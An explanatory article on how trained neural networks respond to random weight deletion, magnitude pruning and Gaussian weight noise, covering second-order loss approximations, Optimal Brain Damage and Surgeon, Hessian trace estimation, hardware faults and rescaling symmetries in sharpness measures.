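# How trained neural networks respond to random weight deletion, magnitude pruning and Gaussian weight noise

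## Three ways to damage a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and a weight-perturbation test then changes them and measures how well the network still performs. Researchers mostly do this in one of three ways: setting randomly chosen weights to zero, setting the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, or adding a random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to each weight.

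The choice among these methods greatly affects how much accuracy a network loses. In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) removed connections from small image classifiers. When they removed the connections with the smallest weights first, accuracy dropped only slightly after 80% were gone. When they removed connections at random, accuracy had already fallen to its lowest level by the time about the same share was gone.

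### Vocabulary

A network processes its input in layers, each made up of units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The results, called the layer's activations, go to the next layer. A weight is therefore the strength of one connection between two units, and large language models have billions of weights.

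The loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over many examples, and training changes the weights in small steps that lower it. For classifiers and language models, the loss on one example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Accuracy, the share of examples on which the network's top answer is correct, is a coarser measure. If damage cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy doesn't change because the top answer is still correct, but the loss on that example rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

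Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on a very large and general body of data. Language models are typically pretrained to predict the next token of ordinary text. Fine-tuning is shorter, later training on narrower data, such as examples of a single task. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one point in training. Researchers can damage each checkpoint in a series to see whether the network's sensitivity to damage changes during training.

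### The three perturbations

Put all the weights of a network into one list, w = (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ), and write the damage as a second list δ of the same length. The damaged network has the weights w + δ. The three kinds of damage differ only in how they fill in δ:

- Random zeroing: δᵢ = −wᵢ with probability p, and δᵢ = 0 otherwise, independently for each weight.
- Magnitude pruning: δᵢ = −wᵢ for the fraction p of the weights with the smallest absolute values |wᵢ|, and δᵢ = 0 for the rest.
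- Gaussian weight noise: every δᵢ is an independent draw from N(0, σ²), the normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

The perturbation strength is p for the two kinds of zeroing and σ for the noise. Names for these methods vary. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) call random zeroing "synapse knockout". They zeroed an exact proportion of a layer's weights instead of deciding at random for each weight, but the two procedures are nearly equivalent with millions of weights. Sulyok and colleagues call removal that starts with the smallest weights "reverse weight order pruning".

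Here are all three applied to one list of ten weights. The random columns show a single draw each.

| Weight | Original | Random zeroing, p = 0.3 | Magnitude pruning, p = 0.3 | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.63 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
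| 7 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.38 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 9 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Sum of the weights | 1.47 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Total size of the changes | – | 1.22 | 0.17 | 0.86 |

Random deletion and magnitude pruning each zeroed three weights, but random deletion changed the list about seven times as much because it happened to zero the second-largest weight. Another draw might have zeroed weight 8, or only two weights. Magnitude pruning gives the same result every time (ties aside), so one run is enough. Results from the random methods need to be averaged over several runs. Cheney and colleagues used three to five draws per setting.

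The three methods treat weight size differently. Random zeroing picks weights regardless of size, but changes each one by its full magnitude. Magnitude pruning zeroes the smallest weights, which changes the list as little as possible for a given number of zeros. Gaussian noise draws from the same distribution for every weight, so a weight of 0.02 tends to change far more in proportion to its size than a weight of 1.20. In the list, weight 6 grew more than fivefold, and weights 5 and 9 changed sign, which zeroing cannot cause.

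In the bottom two rows, the noise changed the ten weights by a total of 0.86 but shifted their sum by only 0.06, because most of the increases and decreases cancelled. If all ten weights lead into one unit and every incoming number is 1, that sum is the unit's total. A shift of about 0.3 would be more typical, but this cancelling is a large part of why networks survive noise. Random zeroing cancels less because it also shrinks the weights, leaving each at (1 − p) times its old value on average, whereas Gaussian noise averages out to no change. The effect of either on the loss depends on how the loss curves around the trained weights.

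### Weights, inputs and activations

Much of the work on robustness concerns changes to the data rather than the weights. For example, Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add noise to the input values and treat the network as a black box. For one unit with the total Σwᵢxᵢ, noise ε on the inputs adds Σwᵢεᵢ, while a change δ in the weights adds Σδᵢxᵢ. Input noise affects only the example it is added to, whereas a weight change affects every example that follows and, in a language model that writes one token at a time, every token.

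Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015) complained in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* that people confuse damage inside a network with errors in its inputs. They reserved "fault tolerance" for the first and "robustness" for the second. The distinction is sound, but many later papers on weight damage still have "robustness" in the title. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) write in *Incorruptible Neural Networks* that many studies have dealt with corrupted inputs and few with random noise in the weights.

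Setting a unit's activation to zero has the same effect as zeroing every weight that leads out of it. Deleting weights in groups like this does more damage than deleting scattered weights. Cheney and colleagues removed whole units from the image classifier AlexNet by zeroing all the weights leading into them, and compared this with removing the same proportion of weights scattered across the layer. At proportions from 10% to 90%, removing whole units did significantly more damage in every comparison but one. A network that tolerates losing a given proportion of scattered weights may therefore not tolerate losing the same proportion of units.

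### Early work on damage

Researchers have deliberately damaged trained networks for nearly as long as they have used backpropagation, the training method still in use. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a small network, NETtalk, to convert English spelling into speech sounds, then added random noise to every weight. The noise was drawn from a uniform rather than Gaussian distribution, between −0.5 and 0.5. Performance barely changed, although the noise had an average magnitude of 0.25, nearly a third of the average weight magnitude of 0.8. Performance declined gradually as the range widened.

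Almost all the weights lay between −2 and 2, and errors of about 0.25 did no harm, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that about 16 distinct values, or four bits per weight, would be enough to store the network. When they retrained a damaged copy, it improved much faster than the original network had from the same level of performance. They attributed the network's tolerance of damage to the way training had spread information across it, leaving no single link or unit essential.

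Psychologists used the same operations to imitate brain injury. *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models* (Small, 1991) describes how Hinton and Shallice damaged a model of reading in 1989 to reproduce the errors of people with acquired dyslexia. They set a proportion of the weights to zero, added a random number to all the weights, or removed some units. Small objected that this kind of dyslexia typically follows an injury to one region of the brain, while the first two operations scatter damage throughout the network. Small's own simulator let the user delete weights selected by absolute value, such as all those below 2.0. All three perturbations were therefore in use or available by 1991, at least in rough form.

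Engineers disagreed about whether neural networks could run on unreliable machines. The survey by Kulakov and colleagues includes a report that a Hopfield network, which recalls stored patterns from partial ones, could tolerate losing up to 40% of its parts, and the hopeful inference that non-critical components need not be very reliable. It also includes findings that tolerance is not automatic and depends on the training algorithm and even on the network's initial state. Later evidence supports the more cautious view, because it shows that tolerance depends on the particular trained weights and not on the architecture alone. In *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019) trained the same architecture with and without a penalty on large weights. At a 50% rate of simulated weight faults, the network trained with the penalty reached 84.78% accuracy,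 while the other reached 54.49%.

### Why people run these tests now

Hardware faults are still the most common reason for studying this kind of damage. The review *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023, since revised) covers 220 articles on the subject published from January 2019 to March 2024. Setting random weights to zero corresponds directly to a "stuck-at-0" fault, in which a connection breaks, or a processor cannot reach part of its memory and reads a zero instead of the weight. Duddu and colleagues simulate this fault by multiplying the weights by a mask of ones and zeros.

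Gaussian noise represents the imprecision of analog chips, which save energy by storing each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and multiplying inside the memory. According to *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), writing to a cell leaves a residual error, reading it back adds noise, and in some devices the conductance drifts downward over time. More precise circuits would help, but the power and chip area they need grow exponentially with precision. The resulting loss of accuracy can be large. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the main matrix multiplications of the language model Llama-3 8B on analog chips and everything else digitally. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.748 to 0.512.

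Jacobson and colleagues give two reasons for modelling weight errors as Gaussian noise with mean zero. They argue that a constant shift in the weights can compensate for any error with a non-zero mean, and that even non-Gaussian errors add up to a roughly Gaussian one once a unit sums over many inputs. This supports the Gaussian shape well, but gives less support for using the same σ for every weight. When Feng and colleagues fitted noise models to errors measured on their chips, a model in which the noise grows with the size of the weight fitted far better than an uncalibrated Gaussian.

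Some hardware faults resemble none of the three perturbations. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) study random flips of single bits in memory. These flips typically affect between one bit in a trillion and one in a hundred billion in error-corrected datacentre memory, and up to about one in a hundred thousand under radiation. They change very few weights but can turn one into infinity, so a network's tolerance to Gaussian noise doesn't show that it will tolerate bit flips. When the researchers had language models write code, nearly all the faulty outputs at low error rates were readable text with bad logic, but above one flipped bit in a billion, all the faulty outputs were gibberish.

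Magnitude pruning is mainly used to compress networks. In principle, a weight set to zero needs neither storage nor multiplication, so deleting most of a network's weights makes it smaller and reduces the computation it needs. Engineers usually alternate pruning with further training to repair the damage. Testing the network right after pruning, before any retraining, isolates how much the deleted weights contributed.

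Some researchers want to predict how a network will cope when its weights change later. Cheney and colleagues were thinking of systems that keep learning in use, such as driverless cars and drones, whose weights may change in unplanned ways. Fine-tuning a language model raises a similar worry, that it may damage abilities the model already has. Random damage is only a stand-in for these changes, because further training moves weights in directions that depend on the new data, and a network might tolerate one kind of change but not the other.

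Finally, damaging a network can help show what training has built. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of identical design to tell apart either two kinds of image that look very different or two that look alike, such as handwritten 7s and 9s. They then pruned the smallest weights or added noise (again uniform), without retraining. Networks trained on the easy pair kept their accuracy much longer in both cases. Test accuracy before the damage had revealed little of this difference, since both kinds of network scored well.

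## How the loss responds to a change in the weights

All three perturbations replace the weights w with w + δ. If δ is small, we can predict how much the loss will rise from its slope and curvature at the trained weights. This prediction explains much of the difference between the three perturbations, and researchers have used it since 1990 to choose which weights to delete. It can be badly wrong, because setting a weight to zero is often not a small change.

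### The second-order approximation

Take a network with a single weight. Near the trained value, a parabola approximates the loss:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gδ + ½hδ²

Here g is the slope of the loss at w, and h is its curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as w changes. With n weights, g becomes the gradient, a list of n slopes, one per weight. The curvature becomes the Hessian H, an n × n table of second derivatives. A diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the curvature when only weight i moves. An off-diagonal entry Hᵢⱼ describes an interaction: how much moving weight j changes the slope for weight i. The change in loss is then

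ΔL ≈ gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

The slope term gᵀδ is the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all the weights. The curvature term is half the sum of Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs of weights, including each weight paired with itself.

The interactions can matter a lot. Suppose two weights each receive an input of 1, the target for their sum is 2, and the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Every entry of H is then 1. If both weights are 1, zeroing either one raises the loss by 0.5, but zeroing both raises it by 2. If the target is instead 0 and the weights are 1 and −1, zeroing either one still raises the loss by 0.5, but zeroing both leaves it unchanged. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns that in language model pruning, weights with small individual scores may have a large joint effect, and weights with large scores may be partly redundant.

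The slope term is usually small, because training adjusts the weights until the average slope is nearly zero. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) explains that positive and negative gradients from different tokens cancel in this average, even when a change in the weights would greatly change the loss on individual tokens. *VisionMX* (2026) adds that pretraining doesn't guarantee a gradient of exactly zero. A penalty on large weights, which most training includes, also leaves some slope, because training stops where the slope of the penalty balances the slope of the loss. Making δ smaller increases the slope term relative to the curvature term, because the slope term shrinks in proportion to δ and the curvature term shrinks with its square.

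When the slope term is negligible, the formula simplifies to ΔL ≈ ½‖δ‖²κ, where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared weight changes and κ is the curvature in the direction of δ. Two changes of equal length can therefore raise the loss by very different amounts if the loss curves more sharply in one direction than in the other. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation for fine-tuning.

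### The expected rise for each perturbation

**Gaussian weight noise.** Each δᵢ is as likely to be positive as negative, so the slope term averages to zero. The draws are independent, so the product δᵢδⱼ also averages to zero for any two different weights. Only the squares δᵢ² remain, and each averages σ²:

E[ΔL] ≈ ½σ² tr(H)

E means the average over random draws, and tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. The trace also equals the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along n perpendicular directions, so tr(H)/n is the average curvature. Gaussian noise spreads over all directions and rarely lines up with the sharpest one, so the rise in loss depends on the average curvature rather than the largest. Doubling σ should quadruple the rise. If σ differs between weights, the rise is ½Σσᵢ²Hᵢᵢ. This formula fits the noise used by Jacobson and colleagues,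 who scale it to the largest weight in each filter, a group of weights in an image network.

**Random zeroing.** Each δᵢ is −wᵢ with probability p and zero otherwise, so it averages −pwᵢ and its square averages pwᵢ². For two different weights, δᵢδⱼ averages p²wᵢwⱼ, because both have to go for the product to differ from zero. Substituting these averages and collecting terms gives

E[ΔL] ≈ −p gᵀw + ½[p(1−p) Σ Hᵢᵢwᵢ² + p² wᵀHw]

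The p² term is the increase in loss, due to curvature, from shrinking every weight by the fraction p, which is what random zeroing does on average. The p(1−p) term is the increase from the scatter around that average. At small p the loss rises in proportion to p, not p², because doubling p deletes twice as many weights but changes each deleted weight by the same amount. Interactions between weights enter only through wᵀHw, so they matter more as p grows.

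Dividing the surviving weights by 1 − p undoes the average shrinkage. DropConnect, which zeroes random weights during training, works this way. The expected rise in loss becomes ½[p/(1−p)] Σ Hᵢᵢwᵢ². Gaussian noise would cause the same rise if its standard deviation were proportional to the size of each weight. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) derives this equivalence for small p. It also shows, without approximating the loss as a parabola, that the effect of rare deletions is a slope term plus the actual change in loss from deleting each weight on its own.

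**Magnitude pruning.** There is no average to take, because the weights alone determine which ones go. If S is the set of removed weights, then

ΔL ≈ −Σ gᵢwᵢ + ½ΣΣ Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ, with i and j running over S only

*The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues, 2019) describes pruning as a limiting case of random zeroing, in which the chosen weights are set to zero with probability 1. Choosing small weights keeps every product wᵢwⱼ small, but does not limit the curvatures that multiply those products.

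Magnitude pruning can remove the wrong weight, as an example with two weights shows. Let w = (2, 0.1) and g = 0, and let H be diagonal with entries 0.1 and 100. Removing the small weight, as magnitude pruning does, raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Removing the large one raises it by ½ × 0.1 × 2² = 0.2. Random zeroing at p = 0.5 is equally likely to remove neither weight, the small one, the large one or both, with loss increases of 0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, so the average increase is 0.35. Random zeroing therefore does less harm on average than magnitude pruning here, though it also removes one weight on average. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.5 on average, nearly all of it through the small weight.

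Large differences in curvature arise easily. The curvature for a weight grows with the square of its input, so a weight whose input is about 32 times larger than another's will have about 1,000 times the curvature.

### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, based a pruning method on the approximation. They wanted to delete the weights that would raise the training error least, but deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error would have taken too long. The full Hessian was also impractical to compute because it had about 6.5 million entries for their network of about 2,600 adjustable weights.

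"Optimal Brain Damage" takes the gradient to be zero because training has finished, ignores interactions between weights, and treats the loss as exactly quadratic. Each weight then has its own saliency, ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ², which is the estimated increase in loss from deleting it. Computing all the diagonal Hessian entries Hᵢᵢ takes about as much computation as one gradient. The procedure is to train the network, delete some weights with low saliency, retrain, and repeat.

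In a network that read handwritten zip codes, deleting weights by saliency raised the error much less than deleting them by magnitude. Random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same graph. The sum of the saliencies also predicted the rise in error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that, the prediction was too low. Le Cun and colleagues attributed this to two of their simplifications. They had ignored interactions between weights, which matter more as more weights are deleted, and they had approximated the loss with a parabola, which is less accurate once larger weights are deleted.

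Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, restored the interactions between weights. The Hessian had large off-diagonal entries in every problem they tried, often as large as the diagonal ones. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes the weight q with the smallest estimated increase in loss, wq²/(2[H⁻¹]qq), where H is the Hessian. In the same step, it adjusts all the other weights to compensate. In the earlier example where two weights of 1 must add up to 2, the method would delete one and raise the other to 2, with essentially no increase in loss. If H has no off-diagonal entries, the estimated increase is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage.

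Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a nine-weight network that computed XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still compute XOR, and retraining couldn't restore the other two. When they repeated the test from other starting points, the simpler methods sometimes selected the right weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. They also pruned a version of NETtalk, the spelling-to-speech network, from 5,546 weights to 1,560 with some retraining, and its test error fell.

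In these terms, pruning by magnitude is the best choice only if the loss has the same curvature in every direction. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) gives a similar condition, that interactions between weights must be weak and the diagonal entries of the Hessian roughly equal. The full Hessian of a modern network is far too large to compute, so most recent methods in this tradition replace it with the Fisher information matrix, an average of products of gradients. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) argues that this substitute isn't accurate enough and calculates the original second-order term instead.

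### Estimating the trace of the Hessian

For a network with a billion weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries. The formula for Gaussian noise needs only the sum of the diagonal, tr(H), which Hutchinson's estimator can approximate without computing the full matrix. The estimator draws random vectors v whose entries are each +1 or −1, and averages vᵀHv over several draws. As *PyHessian* (2019) shows, the expected value of vᵀHv is exactly tr(H). This is because vᵢvⱼ averages zero for different weights, as with Gaussian noise, and vᵢ² is always 1.

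For example, if H is the 2 × 2 table with 1 in every position, vᵀHv is 4 for the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and 0 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average is 2, the trace of H. A single draw could be far off, so *A Modern Analysis of Hutchinson's Trace Estimator* (2020) advises averaging over many. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses ten. Each draw needs the product Hv, which standard software computes by differentiating twice, again without building H.

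Some methods avoid second derivatives. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) moves the weights along a random Gaussian direction, measures the loss at 50 points and fits a parabola. This needs only evaluations of the loss, but the user has to pick a range of steps over which the loss is close to a parabola. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead averages squared gradient lengths, using an identity for losses based on log-probabilities. The identity holds exactly when the answers follow the network's own predicted probabilities.

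A Gaussian noise test is a form of Hutchinson's estimator, and *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses it as one in a proof. If small noise with variance σ² raises the average loss by ΔL, the trace of the Hessian is roughly 2ΔL/σ².

### Where the approximation fails

Deleting a weight can move it too far for the slope and curvature of the loss at its original value to predict the effect accurately. For example, a classifier might have one weight, w = 4, and one training example, on which its loss is log(1 + e^(−w)). Setting w to zero raises the loss from 0.018 to 0.693, an increase of 0.675. At w = 4 the slope is −0.0180 and the curvature is 0.0177, so the second-order Taylor expansion predicts an increase of 0.072 from the slope and 0.141 from the curvature. The total, 0.213, is less than a third of the actual increase. The loss is nearly flat at w = 4 because the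 classifier is already confident, but the curvature is 14 times greater at w = 0, and the expansion does not account for that change.

The formula can also overestimate the damage. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, trained three image classifiers and measured the loss along the gradient direction. Around the minimum, the loss grew more slowly than a parabola, so the formula would predict too large an increase there. They concluded that the parabola holds only very close to the minimum. Watts and colleagues likewise found that the formula usually overestimates the damage from fine-tuning small language models.

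If the loss is smooth, *BARQ* (2026) bounds the approximation's error by a term that grows with the cube of the length of δ, so the error is small when δ is short enough. Networks that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have kinks in their loss, so a change that pushes a unit's total input across zero can make the approximation inaccurate.

Pruning in many steps keeps each change to the weights small. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* on three image classifiers, deleting 98.85% of the weights of the smallest and 95.6% of the others. When they used the Optimal Brain Damage score to delete everything at once, with no penalty on large steps, the loss diverged in all five runs. Deleting the weights over 140 steps and recalculating the scores at each step, without retraining, worked far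 better. The table shows the average rise in training loss in their best settings.

| Rule for choosing weights | Small network (MNIST) | VGG11 (CIFAR10) | PreActResNet18 (CIFAR10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2.02 | 1.84 | 2.23 |
| Curvature only (Optimal Brain Damage) | 1.83 | 0.89 | 1.95 |
| Slope only | 1.17 | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| Slope and curvature | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.22 |

The slope alone did surprisingly well, although the theory usually omits it. A partly pruned network is no longer at a minimum, so its gradient isn't zero. Laurent and colleagues point out that stopping training early, a common way to avoid overfitting, can also leave a nonzero gradient.

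The second-order approximation fits some large language models better than others. Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, rounded the weights of several models to fewer bits and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved, using the KL divergence. The Fisher matrix replaces H in this case, and the slope term is exactly zero because the divergence is lowest when the weights are unchanged. For Qwen3-8B, the ratio of actual to predicted divergence hardly changed as the we change grew from an eighth of the rounding error to all of it, which is consistent with a parabola. For OLMo-2-7B with four-bit weights, the ratio climbed from 1.05 to 1.35 over the same range, so higher-order terms mattered.

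Interactions caused the largest error among the standard models. For Qwen3-32B with four-bit weights, a prediction from the diagonal alone was about five times too low, and still four times too low after Lu and Ni shrank the rounding error to a quarter. They traced almost all of the gap to a single weight matrix, where the rounding errors in two of 25,600 columns happened to align with the gradient. Randomly rounding the weights in that matrix up or down removed the alignment. Ignoring interactions is therefore safer for independent random noise than for a fixed change such as rounding to the nearest value or magnitude pruning.

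Making the weight change smaller doesn't always make the formula accurate. Lu and Ni also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many subnetworks. A tiny change in the weights can send a token to different subnetworks, which makes the output jump. When the weights were rounded to eight bits, the actual damage was 4.1 times the prediction, and it rose to 27 times the prediction when the weight change was scaled down to a quarter of its size.

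Accuracy changes only when the network's top answers change, so even a perfect prediction of the loss wouldn't predict accuracy. In Lu and Ni's tests of Mistral-7B, going from eight-bit to four-bit weights increased the KL divergence from 0.127 to 12.1 per 256-token sequence, but accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell only from 75.0% to 73.2%. The divergence was still only about 0.05 per token, so most top answers were unlikely to change. Accuracy can even improve when the loss gets worse. When Le Cun and colleagues removed an entire layer from an earlier digit-reading network, its squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by half on the test data, yet it misclassified fewer test digits.

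## Measuring strength and damage

A claim that a network tolerates noise of 0.01 means little without the noise's unit, the performance measure and the number of random draws. The unit is the easiest to get wrong, because two networks that compute the same function can lose very different amounts of accuracy under the same noise.

### Scales for the noise

The simplest option is to use the same noise standard deviation, σ, for every weight. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) do this in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, drawing one random direction from a normal distribution and moving all the weights along it by increasing distances. But the same σ is a larger relative change in layers with smaller weights. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 in one layer and 0.2 in another, noise with σ = 0.01 is half the spread of the first layer's weights and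 a twentieth of the second's.

The alternatives tie the noise to the weights in some way, with a constant c as the perturbation strength:

- **Relative to each layer's standard deviation.** With c = 0.1, the two layers above get noise of 0.002 and 0.02.
- **Relative to mean weight size.** Here σ is c times the layer's average absolute weight. For normally distributed weights centred on zero, that average is about 0.8 of the standard deviation, so the same c gives about 20% less noise. The gap is wider in layers with a few very large weights, which raise the standard deviation more than the average.
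- **Relative to the initialisation.** Here σ is c times the spread of the random weights that the layer had before training. Engineers usually set that spread from the number of inputs to each unit.
- **Proportional to each weight.** Here δᵢ = cwᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ comes from N(0, 1). A weight of 1.20 gets 60 times as much noise as a weight of 0.02, and a weight of zero gets none.

The choice of noise scale can determine whether a network seems to become more or less robust during training. Suppose all the weights double between two checkpoints. If σ is fixed or based on the initial weights, both checkpoints get the same amount of noise, but it is half as large relative to the later checkpoint's weights. If σ is proportional to the current weights, the later checkpoint gets twice as much noise. The later checkpoint could easily seem more robust than the earlier one under the first method and less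 robust under the second.

### Rescaling a network without changing its function

Since ReLU only sets negative numbers to zero, ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any positive a. Take a unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v. Multiply w and b by a, and divide v by a. The unit's contribution to the next layer is then

(v/a) · ReLU(aw·x + ab) = (v/a) · a · ReLU(w·x + b) = v · ReLU(w·x + b)

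Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number a, and dividing its outgoing weight by a, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input x. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that each unit can have its own a. It also covers related activation functions, such as squared ReLU, where the outgoing weight has to be divided by a² instead of a.

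A network with two hidden units, no biases and an input of 1 shows how this rescaling affects damage tests. Unit A's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, and unit B's are 0.5 and 0.6, so the output is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3. Rescaling unit A with a = 10 changes its incoming weight to 10 and its outgoing weight to 0.1, but the output is still 1.3.

- **Random zeroing** does the same damage to both versions. Zeroing either of unit A's weights removes its contribution of 1 and leaves 0.3.
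- **Proportional noise** also does the same damage. It multiplies each weight by 1 + cε, and the factors of 10 and 1/10 still cancel.
- **Noise with σ = 0.1 on every weight** typically shifts the output by 0.16 in the original and by 1.0 in the rescaled version. Nearly all of the difference comes from noise on the outgoing weight of 0.1, which the unit's activation of 10 now multiplies.
- **Magnitude pruning** of one weight in four removes unit B's 0.5 from the original, leaving an output of 1. In the rescaled version it removes unit A's 0.1 and leaves 0.3.

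Scales tied to a layer's own weights adjust correctly if every unit in the layer has the same a, but not if only one unit changes. The table applies to tests that damage the weights but not the biases.

| Perturbation | Same damage after rescaling a whole layer? | Same damage after rescaling one unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Random zeroing | Yes | Yes |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Yes | Yes |
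| Noise relative to the layer's standard deviation or mean weight size | Yes | No |
| Magnitude pruning, ranked within each layer | Yes | No |
| Magnitude pruning, ranked across the network | No | No |
| Noise relative to the initialisation | No | No |
| One σ for all weights | No | No |

The saliency in Optimal Brain Damage, ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ², passes both tests. Multiplying a weight by a factor *a* divides its curvature Hᵢᵢ by *a*², so the saliency stays the same and the method picks the same weights for deletion. This is a further advantage over magnitude pruning.

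Modern architectures have similar symmetries. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) lists several for vision transformers, image networks built like language models. For instance, the attention mechanism multiplies two weight matrices, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. A normalisation step after a layer cancels the scale of that layer's weights, so doubling them leaves the function unchanged and halves the effect of noise of a fixed size. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has the rescaling symmetry only approximately.

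### The objection to sharpness measures

Many researchers have argued that a network does better on new data if training ends in a flat region of the loss. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used the rescaling symmetry to attack this idea. They took three definitions of flatness or sharpness and found a problem with each:

- **The volume of the region where the loss stays within a set margin of the minimum.** Rescaling gives an endless series of equivalent networks, so this volume is infinite for every minimum, and all minima count as equally flat.
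- **The trace or largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.** Rescaling can make either as large as anyone likes. If two weights, one leading into a unit and one leading out, each have a curvature of 1, the trace is 2. With a = 10 the curvatures become 0.01 and 100, and the trace is 100.01.
- **The highest loss within a distance ε of the trained weights.** Shrink the first layer until its whole weight vector is no longer than ε, and enlarge the next layer to compensate. A change of length ε can now set the first layer to zero, which leaves a network that gives the same output for every input.

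In each case the function is unchanged, and so is its performance on new data. More broadly, Dinh and colleagues showed that changing how weights describe a function can turn a sharp minimum into a flat one. They concluded that flatness has no meaning for generalisation until one specifies how the weights describe the function.

Several papers revised the sharpness measure in response. *ASAM* (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness, which allows larger changes to larger weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the network's function. Its average-case version is the proportional noise test, which equals ½c²ΣHᵢᵢwᵢ² for small c. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) uses the lowest trace that rescaling the layers can produce, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) bases its measure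 on the Fisher matrix. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* keeps ordinary sharpness but balances it against the length of the weight vector, since simple rescalings that reduce one often increase the other.

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) replied that such counterexamples are artificial, and that in networks people actually train, sharper minima do tend to have higher test error. It cited a comparison of more than 40 measures in which sharpness predicted generalisation best. The argument has some merit. For example, a penalty on large weights favours balanced units, because 1² + 1² is far less than 10² + 0.1². But a network can be less unbalanced than the counterexamples and still distort a comparison.

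Making sharpness invariant to rescaling did not make it a reliable predictor of test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed adaptive sharpness for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and found that its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Across their experiments, it correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with test error. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) accordingly treats invariance to rescaling as necessary but not sufficient for such a measure.

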